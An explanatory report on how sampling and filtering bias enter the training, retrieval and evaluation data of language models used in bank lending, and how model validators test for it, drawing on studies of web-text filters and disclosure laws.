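# Sampling and bias in the text data behind generative AI, and how validators test for them in financial decisions

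## Language models in finance and the validator's job

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Banks and other lenders use these models to read loan documents, summarise telephone calls and draft the papers that credit officers rely on. Building and testing a model both involve sampling, which means choosing some cases to represent many. The developer chooses the texts the model learns from, and the bank chooses the cases it tests the model on. Neither sample is usually random. A sample has selection bias if the way cases entered it makes it differ systematically from its target population, which is all the cases someone wants to draw a conclusion about.

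Looking for such problems is part of a validator's job. A validator is a person or team, independent of the developers, who tests whether a model is fit for its intended use. In *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) say this check is needed because a model may contain fundamental errors and because people may use a correct model in conditions for which it was never meant. They add that developers can do some of the early testing, as long as independent reviewers then challenge it.

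Sudjianto and Zhang were writing about predictive models, such as a scorecard that turns a borrower's income and payment history into a probability of default. A scorecard has a limited number of inputs, each in its own field, and the bank often holds the data behind it. A language model works on unstructured data, which is text, speech or images not arranged in fixed fields, and another company has usually trained it. In a worldwide survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of financial firms said they build internal workflows on external foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others adapt to their own tasks.

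### How a language model is built and used

Training begins with the pretraining corpus, the very large body of text from which the model first learns. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does come next. A probability of 0.2 for the right token costs 1.61; a probability of 0.8 costs only 0.22. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the average penalty over all $N$ tokens:

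$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Sampling affects training through this formula because every token in the sum has the same weight. A subject that fills a thousand times as many pages as another therefore has about a thousand times the weight in training. Developers can change the balance by repeating some sources and using less of others, which is a further stage of selection.

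In the white paper *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, Breeden (2025), who heads an analytics firm, traces the main difficulty for validators to how language models are trained. Earlier machine-learning models each solved one specific problem. A language model instead learns to predict the next token across the broadest possible range of contexts, which makes it useful for almost anything but hard to test against a single purpose.

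After pretraining, the model can continue a text but is not yet good at following instructions. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour, such as call transcripts paired with summaries that experienced staff wrote. In preference training, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. The raters are a sample of people, with their own ideas of what makes a good answer. Companies that sell foundation models normally do both kinds of training before release. A bank can then fine-tune the model again on its own material or leave it as it is.

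A person or program uses the model by sending it a prompt, which contains instructions and any text the task concerns. The model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Breeden adds that small changes in the prompt's wording can alter the output significantly.

Many financial systems also use retrieval. The bank first splits a set of documents, called the retrieval corpus, into passages and computes an embedding for each passage. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have embeddings that are close together. When an employee asks a question, the system computes the question's embedding, finds the passages with the nearest embeddings and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. The bank can change what the system draws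 on by changing the documents, without changing the model's parameters.

### What lenders use the models for

A model makes a lending decision if its output determines whether an applicant gets a loan, how large the loan is or what it costs. It feeds a decision if its output goes to a person or another model that then makes the decision. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns work that feeds decisions.

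The clearest example is the credit memo, the document that sets out a borrower's business, finances and risks for the people who approve the loan. McKinsey's *Embracing generative AI in credit risk* describes a tool that extracts and collects information, analyses the financial figures, produces charts and writes sections of the memo to preset instructions. A portfolio manager then reviews the draft alongside an estimate of the tool's confidence. IACPM and McKinsey (2025) surveyed credit portfolio managers and found that the uses institutions were prioritising included this kind of underwriting support and early warnings about existing loans.

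Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), who work at the US bank Wells Fargo, list similar uses in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, including a model that summarises customers' calls to show what they complain about and a chatbot that finds and condenses outside research for credit memos. Language models also extract data from lending documents, according to *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) by Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, who validate such systems at the Italian firm Prometeia. Some lenders report saving a lot of time. Customers Bank in Pennsylvania closed commercial loans in seven days instead of the usual 30 to 60 in a pilot of its AI process, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026).

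It is harder to establish how often a model decides by itself. The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Two years earlier, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had put foundation models at 17% of use cases. The two figures show rapid growth, but not its exact rate, because the categories and respondents differ.

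In the 2026 survey, the regulators also asked 105 firms about agents, systems in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools. Four in five firms had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support decisions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to use them within a year, for sensitive steps such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The regulators presented these results as evidence only about the firms that took part.

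Taken together, the sources support the claim that language models are common in the preparation of credit decisions, but there is little evidence so far that they often make the decision alone. The Cambridge researchers found that 54% of financial firms were piloting or using AI in credit risk and underwriting, and PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score borrowers as well as draft memos, often without updating their own rules. These findings are consistent with the claim because "AI" here includes the statistical scoring models that lenders used long before language models, and a score need not be an approval.

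Human sign-off is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because whoever drafts a memo chooses which facts the credit officer sees first and which ones the officer never sees. AI use may also be associated with a different mix of loans, even where people still approve them. Avaradi, Halbersleben and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending*, found that heavier use of AI at US banks is associated with a smaller share of small-business lending, which relies more on personal and business relationships than on credit scores and financial statements. This association covers all kinds of AI, so it cannot isolate the effect of language models.

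### Four datasets

A validator who asks whether the data are representative has to specify which dataset. Sampling matters in four datasets, and the bank has much more control over some than others.

| Dataset | Who selects it | Can the bank inspect it? | What it ought to represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | The model's developer | Rarely | No agreed population |
| Fine-tuning set | The developer before release; the bank or a vendor for a particular task | Its own examples, yes; other companies' examples, rarely | The cases that the task will bring |
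| Retrieval corpus | The bank, often with research it buys in | Yes | The documents that bear on questions staff will ask |
| Evaluation sample | The bank's developers and validators; outsiders, if it is a public benchmark | Yes, if it is the bank's own | The cases that the system will meet in use |

The pretraining corpus is the largest of the four and the one a bank knows least about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider its integrity virtually impossible to test. Breeden advises banks to stop trying to audit other companies' foundation models and to document what they control: their fine-tuning data, their prompts and any changes they make after training. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves a gap in the evidence where the bank depends most on others. In the UK survey, third-party systems made up 39% of all AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. About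 a third of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI.

A sample can only be representative of a particular population, and nobody has defined the population that a general-purpose model's pretraining corpus should represent. It might be everything that people have written, or everything that today's users will ask about. A bank can define the population for its own fine-tuning set. If the task is to summarise complaints, the examples should cover the kinds of complaint that customers make, in roughly the proportions in which they make them, but with enough of the rare kinds for the model to learn from.

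The retrieval corpus is easy to overlook because nobody trains on it. Payzun and colleagues treat it as part of the model's working knowledge and say validators should check it for duplicates, language coverage and representativeness, as they would training data. A bank can read every document in the corpus, but if some of them are purchased research, an outside analyst chose which companies and sectors to cover.

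The evaluation sample is the set of cases on which the bank scores the model's outputs. A skew in this sample changes only what the bank believes about the system, whereas a skew in the other three, such as the training data or the retrieval corpus, changes what the system does. The two kinds of skew can hide each other. For example, if a bank fine-tunes and tests a call summariser on English-language calls, the summariser may do badly on Spanish calls and the test will not show it.

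Public benchmarks raise the same problem, since someone else drew the sample. Payzun and colleagues describe benchmarks as "sampling instruments" that measure how a model performs on known types of task and may not reflect a particular bank's documents, products or mix of languages. One of their examples is FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. If a lender approved a tool for drafting memos on family farms because of a high FinanceBench score, it would be relying on a test of the wrong population.

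### Three meanings of "bias"

People who work on lending models use the word "bias" for at least three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate's average over many repetitions of the same procedure and the true value. In writing about AI, bias often means a disparity, which is a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups, whatever its cause or legality. In legal argument, it tends to mean unlawful discrimination. This includes disparate treatment, which is treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic (an attribute such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination). It can also include disparate impact, which is a neutral practice that harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Each of these three kinds of bias can occur without the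 other two.

A bank wants to know how often its call summariser leaves out a key fact. Short calls make up 80% of the total, and the model fails on 3% of them; on long calls it fails on 13%. The true failure rate is therefore 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 13% = 5%. To save time, the reviewers check only short calls and report 3%, which is two percentage points too low. Checking a hundred thousand short calls instead of a thousand would not correct this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not selection bias. If long calls are equally common among all groups of customers, the error involves no disparity between groups and no discrimination.

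A lender counts every application it received in a year and finds that it approved 72% of applicants from one ethnic group and 64% from another. Because the count includes every application, there is no sampling error. Suppose that the whole gap comes from a limit on debt relative to income, that the lender applies the limit identically to everyone, that it predicts default well, and that no less harmful rule would serve the same purpose. The eight-point disparity is real and worth investigating, but on these facts it is not unlawful discrimination, because the lender has a justification for the rule.

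*Discrimination hidden by equal approval rates.* Another lender requires a credit score of 680 from women and 660 from men. The women who apply happen to have higher scores, so 60% of each sex pass. The records are complete and the approval rates are equal, but the lender turned away every woman who scored between 660 and 679 and would have approved a man with the same score. A validator can detect this disparity by comparing men and women with equal scores, but not by comparing overall approval rates.

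Representative samples of unfair decisions cause lenders the most trouble. Suppose that a bank's loan officers approved 80% of well-qualified applicants from group A and 65% of equally qualified applicants from group B, with no good reason for the difference. The bank randomly samples 2,500 of these files from each group to fine-tune a model that will recommend approval or refusal. Each approval rate in the sample will usually fall within two percentage points of the true one. The sample accurately reflects the officers' decisions, so a validator who checked only whether it was representative would pass it.

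A model that learns from the sample learns to imitate the officers. Suppose they mostly refused people from a certain neighbourhood, which the application letters mention. The neighbourhood is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. If the bank scores models by their agreement with other past decisions, a model that uses the neighbourhood will score higher than one that approves every well-qualified applicant, because the first will agree with the officers on nearly every file and the second on only 65% of group B's files. A larger or more careful sample of the same decisions would not help. The bank needs a different target, such as whether borrowers repaid, or what a fresh reviewer would decide under the bank's written policy.

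### The Wells Fargo framework

Bhattacharyya and colleagues set out a full programme of checks for generative models, which they present as their own view, not the bank's. They based it on the 2011 US guidance on model risk (SR 11-7), which regulators have since replaced. Harker (2026) points out in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that more recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules for banks' use of AI. Much of the detail therefore still comes from practitioners.

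The process starts with a risk rating, which sets the minimum amount of testing. The rating depends on how much the business relies on the model's output, how much damage an error could do, how complex the model is and whether the necessary controls are feasible. Developers test the model first. Validators then review that work and run their own tests, which cover conceptual soundness and outcome analysis. They also review the plan for monitoring the model in use.

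To assess conceptual soundness, validators check whether the design and the data suit the task. They review the research literature on the chosen foundation model, the quality of the data, and the model's specification, including its prompts. They also assess explainability, test for fairness, and benchmark the model against alternatives, including simpler ones. In outcome analysis, validators examine what the model produces. They measure performance, try to reproduce the outputs, alter the inputs slightly to see whether the answers remain stable, look for kinds of text on which the model does badly, and check for false statements and offensive language.

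"Data sampling and bias" is part of the data quality review, and fairness testing is a separate review. The sampling review deals mainly with the evaluation sample. This sample cannot be very large because people have to read each output and judge it on several dimensions, but the paper requires it to represent the population and be big enough to support a conclusion. If the records offer no natural way to divide the texts, the paper suggests clustering them by embedding and drawing from each cluster. To test the outputs for fairness, validators compare measurements for protected and non-protected groups, or run the model on public datasets that researchers built to reveal bias.

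The two reviews are worth keeping separate because a model can pass one and fail the other. The call summariser that reviewers tested only on short calls fails the sampling review, although it treats all groups alike. The model that imitates unfair loan officers has a sound sample but should fail the fairness test. The sampling review naturally comes first, because defects in the evaluation sample also affect the fairness test that uses it. If the sample holds only twelve applications from some group, a single mistake changes that group's error rate by more than eight percentage points. Neither review can settle whether a lender has broken the law, which also depends on the lender's reasons and the alternatives it had.

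The paper reports no experiments, and its framework sets no sample sizes or thresholds, so two validators could follow it faithfully and reach different verdicts on the same model. The framework's main remedy for unfair output is a set of guardrail models that screen what the main model writes. These can catch a slur but are much less likely to catch a credit memo that leaves out a borrower's strong cash flow, because nothing in the memo is offensive and a disparity would show only when someone compares many memos across groups.

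Payzun and colleagues propose broader data checks that cover the retrieval corpus as well as training and test data. They want results reported by category, along with the worst individual failures, because an average can hide a rare but serious error. They also argue that no bank should approve a system on benchmark scores alone. Their position paper draws on consulting experience rather than a trial of the approach.

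Breeden would instead make monitoring the main control. A language model can respond unpredictably to unusual inputs and changing contexts, so tests before launch reveal less about how it will behave than they would for a scorecard. Banks are usually advised to have staff watch the outputs, but people who watch for rare failures lose their alertness and come to trust the automated answer. Breeden would have a second language model compare a sample of messages with a list of statements that should hold for any compliant message, and send the doubtful ones to a human reviewer. This scheme needs a well-drawn sample as much as any test before launch does. It also needs banks to do the monitoring. In the UK survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

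## How web text is selected for training

Most of the text in a pretraining corpus comes from the web, but developers discard most of the web text they collect. A program called a crawler gathers pages, and other programs keep those in the wanted languages, remove duplicates, drop pages that contain forbidden words and score the rest for quality. The developer then decides how much weight to give each source in training. The order of these steps varies somewhat, but a page must pass every step to reach the model.

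Small differences in pass rates compound over several steps. If one group's pages pass each of five independent steps 90% of the time and another group's pass 80% of the time, 59% of the first group's pages reach the model, compared with 33% of the second group's.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much text remains after common filters are applied. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers start with, and used the filtering recipes of two public training corpora, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline.

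| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English pages only | 28.2% |
| Rules against repetitive text only | 45.3% |
| Rule requiring common English words only | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb (the three filters above and similar ones) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

A model trained on DCLM-Baseline learns from about one token in fifty of the archive, which is itself a selection from the web.

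### Crawling, language and duplicates

A crawler finds new pages largely by following links from pages it already has, so it can easily miss a page that few others link to. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, cites research showing that the way crawlers select pages can over-represent older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI operate their own crawlers, and outsiders do not know how those crawlers find pages or which pages they collect first.

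Even before crawling begins, web text leaves out many people because they publish little or nothing online. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that an active minority of users produces most web content and that people from rich, Western, educated societies are over-represented in that minority. Most conversations, private letters and loan files are not on the open web.

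Next, a language identifier estimates the probability that each page is in English, or another language the developer wants, and the developer removes pages that score below a chosen cutoff. The best evidence on whose pages are removed at this step comes from *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers searched 24 snapshots of Common Crawl from 2020 to 2023 and found 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. From these descriptions they extracted the site's topic, the owner's occupation and the country. They then took another page from each site and ran ten filters on it, four for language and six for quality.

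All the pages were at least partly in English, but the language filters gave pages from Asia lower scores, even after the researchers allowed for differences in topic. One widely used identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages were bilingual, with an English text next to its translation, and a filter that gives the whole page one score handles those badly. In other cases the identifier misclassified English as another language because the text contained foreign names of people, places or products. The study probably understates the loss, because the researchers had excluded every page that a first identifier scored below 0.5.

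Removing duplicates cuts down text that appears on many sites, such as privacy policies and other boilerplate. A standard notice that a thousand lenders publish might then count only once. This saves computing time and stops the model from memorising stock phrases, but the corpus no longer shows how often people meet a given text. Lucy and her co-authors did not measure whether duplicate removal affects some groups more than others, so although such an effect is plausible, there is no good estimate of its size.

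### Blocklists

A blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word, whatever the context. One well-known list of sexual vocabulary helped filter C4, a public corpus. C4 exists in versions with and without the list applied, so researchers can see exactly what the list removed.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions of C4 in *Data Caricatures*, a study of African American Language. Many African Americans, though not all, use this variety of English, as do some other people. The researchers identified candidate texts with a classifier that estimates how closely a text matches the language of different demographic groups. Without the blocklist, C4 has 395 million documents, and the classifier labelled 447,032 of them as African American Language. With the blocklist, it has 365 million documents, 280,604 of them with that label. The blocklist thus removed about 8% of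 all documents but 37% of those labelled as African American Language.

The blocklist also changed which features of the dialect remained. Sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the most frequently detected feature before filtering and much less prominent after it. A developer might well want to exclude some of the removed texts, and many of the labelled texts were song lyrics or fragments of lyrics. But the list did not reliably separate acceptable texts from unacceptable ones. Annotators judged 29% of the labelled texts that remained to be inappropriate for a model to produce, although they agreed poorly with one another.

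In a more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on English sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot that mention people's gender or origin. One filter, a list of sexual vocabulary, flagged 77% of sentences about transgender people, compared with 49% of those about cisgender people, and 61% of sentences about women, compared with 47% of those about men.

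These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not mean that the list removes half of all web text about men. They also depend on the other filters. If the sexual-vocabulary list catches more of the flagged sentences about transgender people, the other filters' shares of those sentences can fall even if those filters are no more lenient. A slur list did flag transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, 3.5% against 5.7%. The audit is good evidence that word lists treat groups differently, but it does not measure the overall probability that text about each group is removed.

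Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, chosen to include many on which the automated systems disagreed. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. This suggests that a lot of what these filters catch is harmless, but a study with two annotators and a sample weighted towards hard cases cannot establish a general error rate.

### How a quality filter works

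A quality filter is a rule or classifier that decides which of the remaining pages are good enough to keep. The simplest filters are rules, and a common set, devised for DeepMind's Gopher model, removes pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, or that contain too few common words such as "the" and "that". Lucy and colleagues found that these rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 40% from online stores, but only about 20% from financial and legal sites. Many of the shopping pages were mostly pictures and lists of product names, with few ordinary sentences.

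Other filters are classifiers that learn from examples. The best documented is the one OpenAI built for GPT-3 in 2020. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. For positive examples they took 240 million words in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For negative examples they took 240 million words of ordinary Common Crawl text. The classifier is a logistic regression, which gives every word or short phrase $j$ a weight $w_j$ and turns the weighted total for a page into a score between 0 and 1:

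$$P(\text{high quality} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

$x_j$ measures how often phrase $j$ occurs on the page, and $b$ is a constant. A total of 2 in the inner brackets gives a score of 0.88, and a total of −1 gives 0.27. Training raises the weights of phrases that are more common in the reference texts and lowers those of phrases that are more common on ordinary pages. A developer can then drop every page that scores below a cutoff or, as OpenAI did, select pages at random, with higher-scoring pages more likely to be kept.

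Nobody in this procedure labels texts as well or badly written. The negative examples are typical web pages, many of them good. The classifier therefore estimates how closely a page resembles the reference texts, so whoever chooses those texts defines what counts as good writing, even if they chose them mainly for convenience. The rebuilt filter separated the two kinds of text with 92% accuracy, so it had learned the distinction well, but this does not show whether the distinction has anything to do with quality.

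Gururangan and colleagues found that the filter's scores did not differ significantly between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. Among 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the question the candidate had answered. Essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

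The reference texts also come from a narrow set of authors. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and British and American news organisations were the most common sources. Using such texts to define quality therefore favours writing that resembles their authors' own.

### Whose pages the filters remove

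To find out whose writing the GPT-3 filter would keep, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which gave them the same kind of text by people from different places. They then matched the schools to census data. Larger schools and schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher average scores.

Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, a one-percentage-point rise in the average score was associated with either a doubling of local home values or a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. When the effects are combined, the study's estimates imply that a school in a fully urban county, where 60% of adults nearby have degrees and the median home costs $800,000, would score about 8.5 points higher than one of equal size in a county that is 60% rural, where 20% have degrees and the median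 home costs $200,000. But these factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. In a separate analysis of opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The schools were not a random sample, since all of them used the same website template.

*AboutMe* confirmed the importance of subject matter on a much larger scale. Lucy and colleagues simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages under each classifier. A filter that ignored occupation would remove about 10% of every occupation's pages, but the GPT-3 filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents'. When the researchers kept only the top 10%, 38% of news correspondents' pages survived. Modern practice is closer to this second simulation, because the last two stages of the DCLM-Baseline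 recipe keep only about a sixth of the text that reaches them.

Less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, almost every filter kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages. The filters favour certain subjects, and therefore people who work on them, rather than simply favouring the powerful. This is awkward for mortgage lenders because the pages removed most often include those of people who describe houses for a living. How the gaps affect financial text is a separate question.

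Those two studies tested filters from 2020 to 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest as descriptions of practice. Deas and colleagues covered later filters. They measured African American Language in 12 public corpora, some released in 2024, and tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters. In most of the corpora, a classifier labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American Language. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages with educational value, about a thirtieth of the share in the more loosely filtered FineWeb.

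The filter test used equal numbers of documents that the classifier labelled with high confidence as African American Language and as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave lower scores to the African American Language documents, and were therefore more likely to remove them. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference text, which suggests that Wikipedia-based filters are not always the worst for minority dialects.

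The finding about the 13 filters is weaker than it appears, because the classifier made many mistakes. Three annotators who speak the dialect checked a sample of the texts it had labelled in C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The filter test used documents with a probability of at least 0.8, the range in which the classifier did worst. Some of the 13 filters may therefore have been marking down lists of names, which most developers would want to remove, rather than the dialect.

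A second test avoided this problem by using texts of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters gave higher scores to transcripts of African American speakers in conversation than to tweets and hip hop lyrics. The test had no comparable texts in mainstream English, so it cannot show whether the filters treat the two varieties equally. It suggests that the sources matter at least as much as the filters, because transcripts of everyday speech are rare online and filters can only select from text the crawler has collected.

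### Newer filters, and none

Some developers now have a language model rate pages against a written definition of quality. People can read and dispute the definition, but the ratings also depend on what the model learned from its own filtered training data.

Mohri and colleagues question whether filtering is needed at all. They trained models of different sizes on their Common Crawl sample and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better when trained on filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version, provided they trained for long enough. The larger models could even learn from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. The researchers scored all the models mainly by how well they predicted text from conventional corpora, including C4, which should have favored the models trained on filtered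 text.

If developers adopted this approach, groups that filters now exclude would get more weight, but that may take a long time. The researchers estimate that training on a full archive of 240 trillion tokens would outperform training on text selected by the RefinedWeb filters at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. Using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly 700 times the computation needed to train a trillion-parameter model once on the whole archive. Training on everything would also not correct for the crawler's own selection of pages, and the researchers did not measure how well the models handled particular dialects or groups.

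### Mixing the sources

The surviving web text joins other sources, such as books, computer code and licensed material. The developer can change a source's weight by repeating it. If source $k$ has $n_k$ tokens and the model trains on it $r_k$ times, the source's share of training is

$$s_k = \frac{n_k r_k}{\sum_j n_j r_j}$$

Repeating some sources during training reduces the weight of the others, even if none of their text is removed. Suppose a corpus has 950 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion from encyclopaedias and textbooks. If the model is trained on each once, the reference works make up 5% of the training data. If it is trained on them four times and on the web text once, their share rises to 17% and the web's falls from 95% to 83%.

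Mixing can also correct an imbalance created by an earlier step. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that the DCLM quality classifier probably gives prose too much weight relative to code. A mix of 70% filtered web text and 30% separately selected code produced the best models overall. This worked because programmers can easily recognise code and test whether a model writes it well. A developer who wanted to restore text from home inspectors or speakers of a minority dialect would first have to notice that it was missing.

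### Representative of whom?

Judging whether a pretraining corpus is representative requires a target population, and there is no agreed one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that nobody can draw a uniform random sample of everything people have written, and conclude that there is no truly general-purpose corpus. Someone has to choose the target population, and how unrepresentative the corpus is depends on that choice.

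How much a corpus underrepresents a dialect depends on the target population. Suppose that speakers of a dialect make up 5% of a country's population, write 1% of its web text and, after filtering, account for 0.5% of a corpus. The dialect's share of the corpus is then a tenth of its share of the population, half of its share of web text, and a fortieth of its share of customers at a bank where one in five speaks it.

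The argument for *all speakers* is that, in fairness, people who will live with a technology should have a share in it whether or not they publish. Deas and colleagues implicitly take this view when they compare their corpora with US demographics. But most speech leaves no written record, so a developer could meet this target only by commissioning transcripts or by repeating the few that exist many times. Even if a corpus had the right share of a dialect, a model could learn a caricature of it. The annotators thought that about half of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to have been written by native speakers, and some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements.

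The population of *all writers* is closer to what a crawler can collect, and it makes filters easy to judge by comparing the text before and after filtering. But it leaves every inequality in who writes uncorrected. It is also ambiguous, because when a small minority produces most of the words, counting each writer once gives a very different population from counting each word once.

A validator can list and sample only one of these populations, *the bank's own customers*. This population suits the fine-tuning set and the evaluation sample well. It is impractical as a standard for pretraining because one general-purpose model serves thousands of firms with different customers, and no bank's customers write enough to train it. It also excludes people who were refused by the bank or never applied, so a lender that wants to treat applicants fairly needs a wider population than its own files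 contain.

Validators need to know whether the model has seen enough of each kind of text to handle it well. This does not require proportional shares, since a rare dialect may need more than its share and a common one can do with less. Validators can therefore test the model's performance on texts from the people the bank serves, instead of testing whether the corpus is proportional. The composition of the corpus still matters because it helps validators decide where to look for problems.

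### Can anyone check a pretraining corpus?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Wells Fargo think nobody can test this data because foundation models train on petabytes of text. They consider it equally hopeless to curate the data to control for bias, so they rely on guardrail models.

Even a very large corpus can be measured from a random sample, because the precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. If 0.1% of documents have some feature, a random sample of a million documents will contain about 1,000 of them, give or take 60, whether the corpus holds one billion documents or 50 billion. Deas and colleagues estimated the share of African American Language in FineWeb, which has 48.6 billion documents, from a sample of 38 million. Their difficulty was the dialect classifier's poor accuracy, which a larger sample would not have improved.

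Open corpora also allow searches for particular texts. The same researchers looked for strings of eight or more tokens that C4 shares with a collection of hip hop lyrics, and found them in about 12% of the documents labelled as African American Language. A validator could search for benchmark questions in the same way, to check whether the training data might have included the answers.

The main obstacle for validators is access to the training data. They can inspect C4 or FineWeb, but the model a bank buys probably learned from something else. Models with freely downloadable parameters are of limited help, because developers usually keep the data back. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. However, a Swiss public consortium released a model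 together with its data and training code. The Wells Fargo team's claim about testing is wrong for a model like that, but right in practice for a closed model, because the developer will not show the data. Their claim about curation holds for a bank that buys a finished model, but developers routinely curate their corpora, as every step above illustrates.

### What developers disclose

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. One, California's AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), developers must post a "high-level summary" of the training data for systems made available to the public since January 2022. The summary must cover 12 categories, including how the developer acquired, cleaned and filtered the data. According to another law firm's alert, Crowell's *California’s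 AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), the law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

The disclosures so far have given little detail. OpenAI's statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr observes that such statements give no way to judge how a dataset might affect particular populations. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's first filing was similarly general. Elon Musk's xAI argued in court that the law compels speech and forces the company to reveal trade secrets. xAI lost in March 2026 and is appealing.

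The European Union's AI Act requires more. Developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. This duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded the five summaries they could find in March 2026. Four passed, including the Swiss consortium's, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed, and OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. These results show what the companies did when they faced no penalty. The passing grades also show that small teams can comply, which undercuts the argument that the task is too burdensome.

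*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest broad comparison, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell to about 41, from 58 a year earlier. New indicators and new companies may partly explain the fall, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. Training data was among the most opaque subjects, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and companies that sell mainly to businesses did considerably better than the rest. A bank's choice of supplier therefore affects how much information it can get.

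Even with full compliance, a validator could not tell from a list of sources which pages a quality filter removed or why the developer chose that filter. A more useful disclosure would give the share of pages that each step removed, by region, topic and occupation, as *AboutMe* did for English pages under public filters. Developers could produce such figures without releasing any of the text.

Until they do, a bank can still go beyond guardrails. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) proposes that insurers record what they know about a model's training populations, periods and objectives, along with the gaps that prevent them from tracing a suspected bias. It also proposes that they compare, on one task, the pretrained model as supplied with an adapted version and a model trained only on the insurer's own data. If the supplied model does worse than the insurer's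 own model on a region that the web covers poorly, for example, the pretraining is a likely cause. A lender could do the same with a narrow task such as sorting complaints, for which it has enough examples to train a small model, but not with drafting credit memos, because no bank has enough text to train a model from scratch to write them.

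## Skews in financial text

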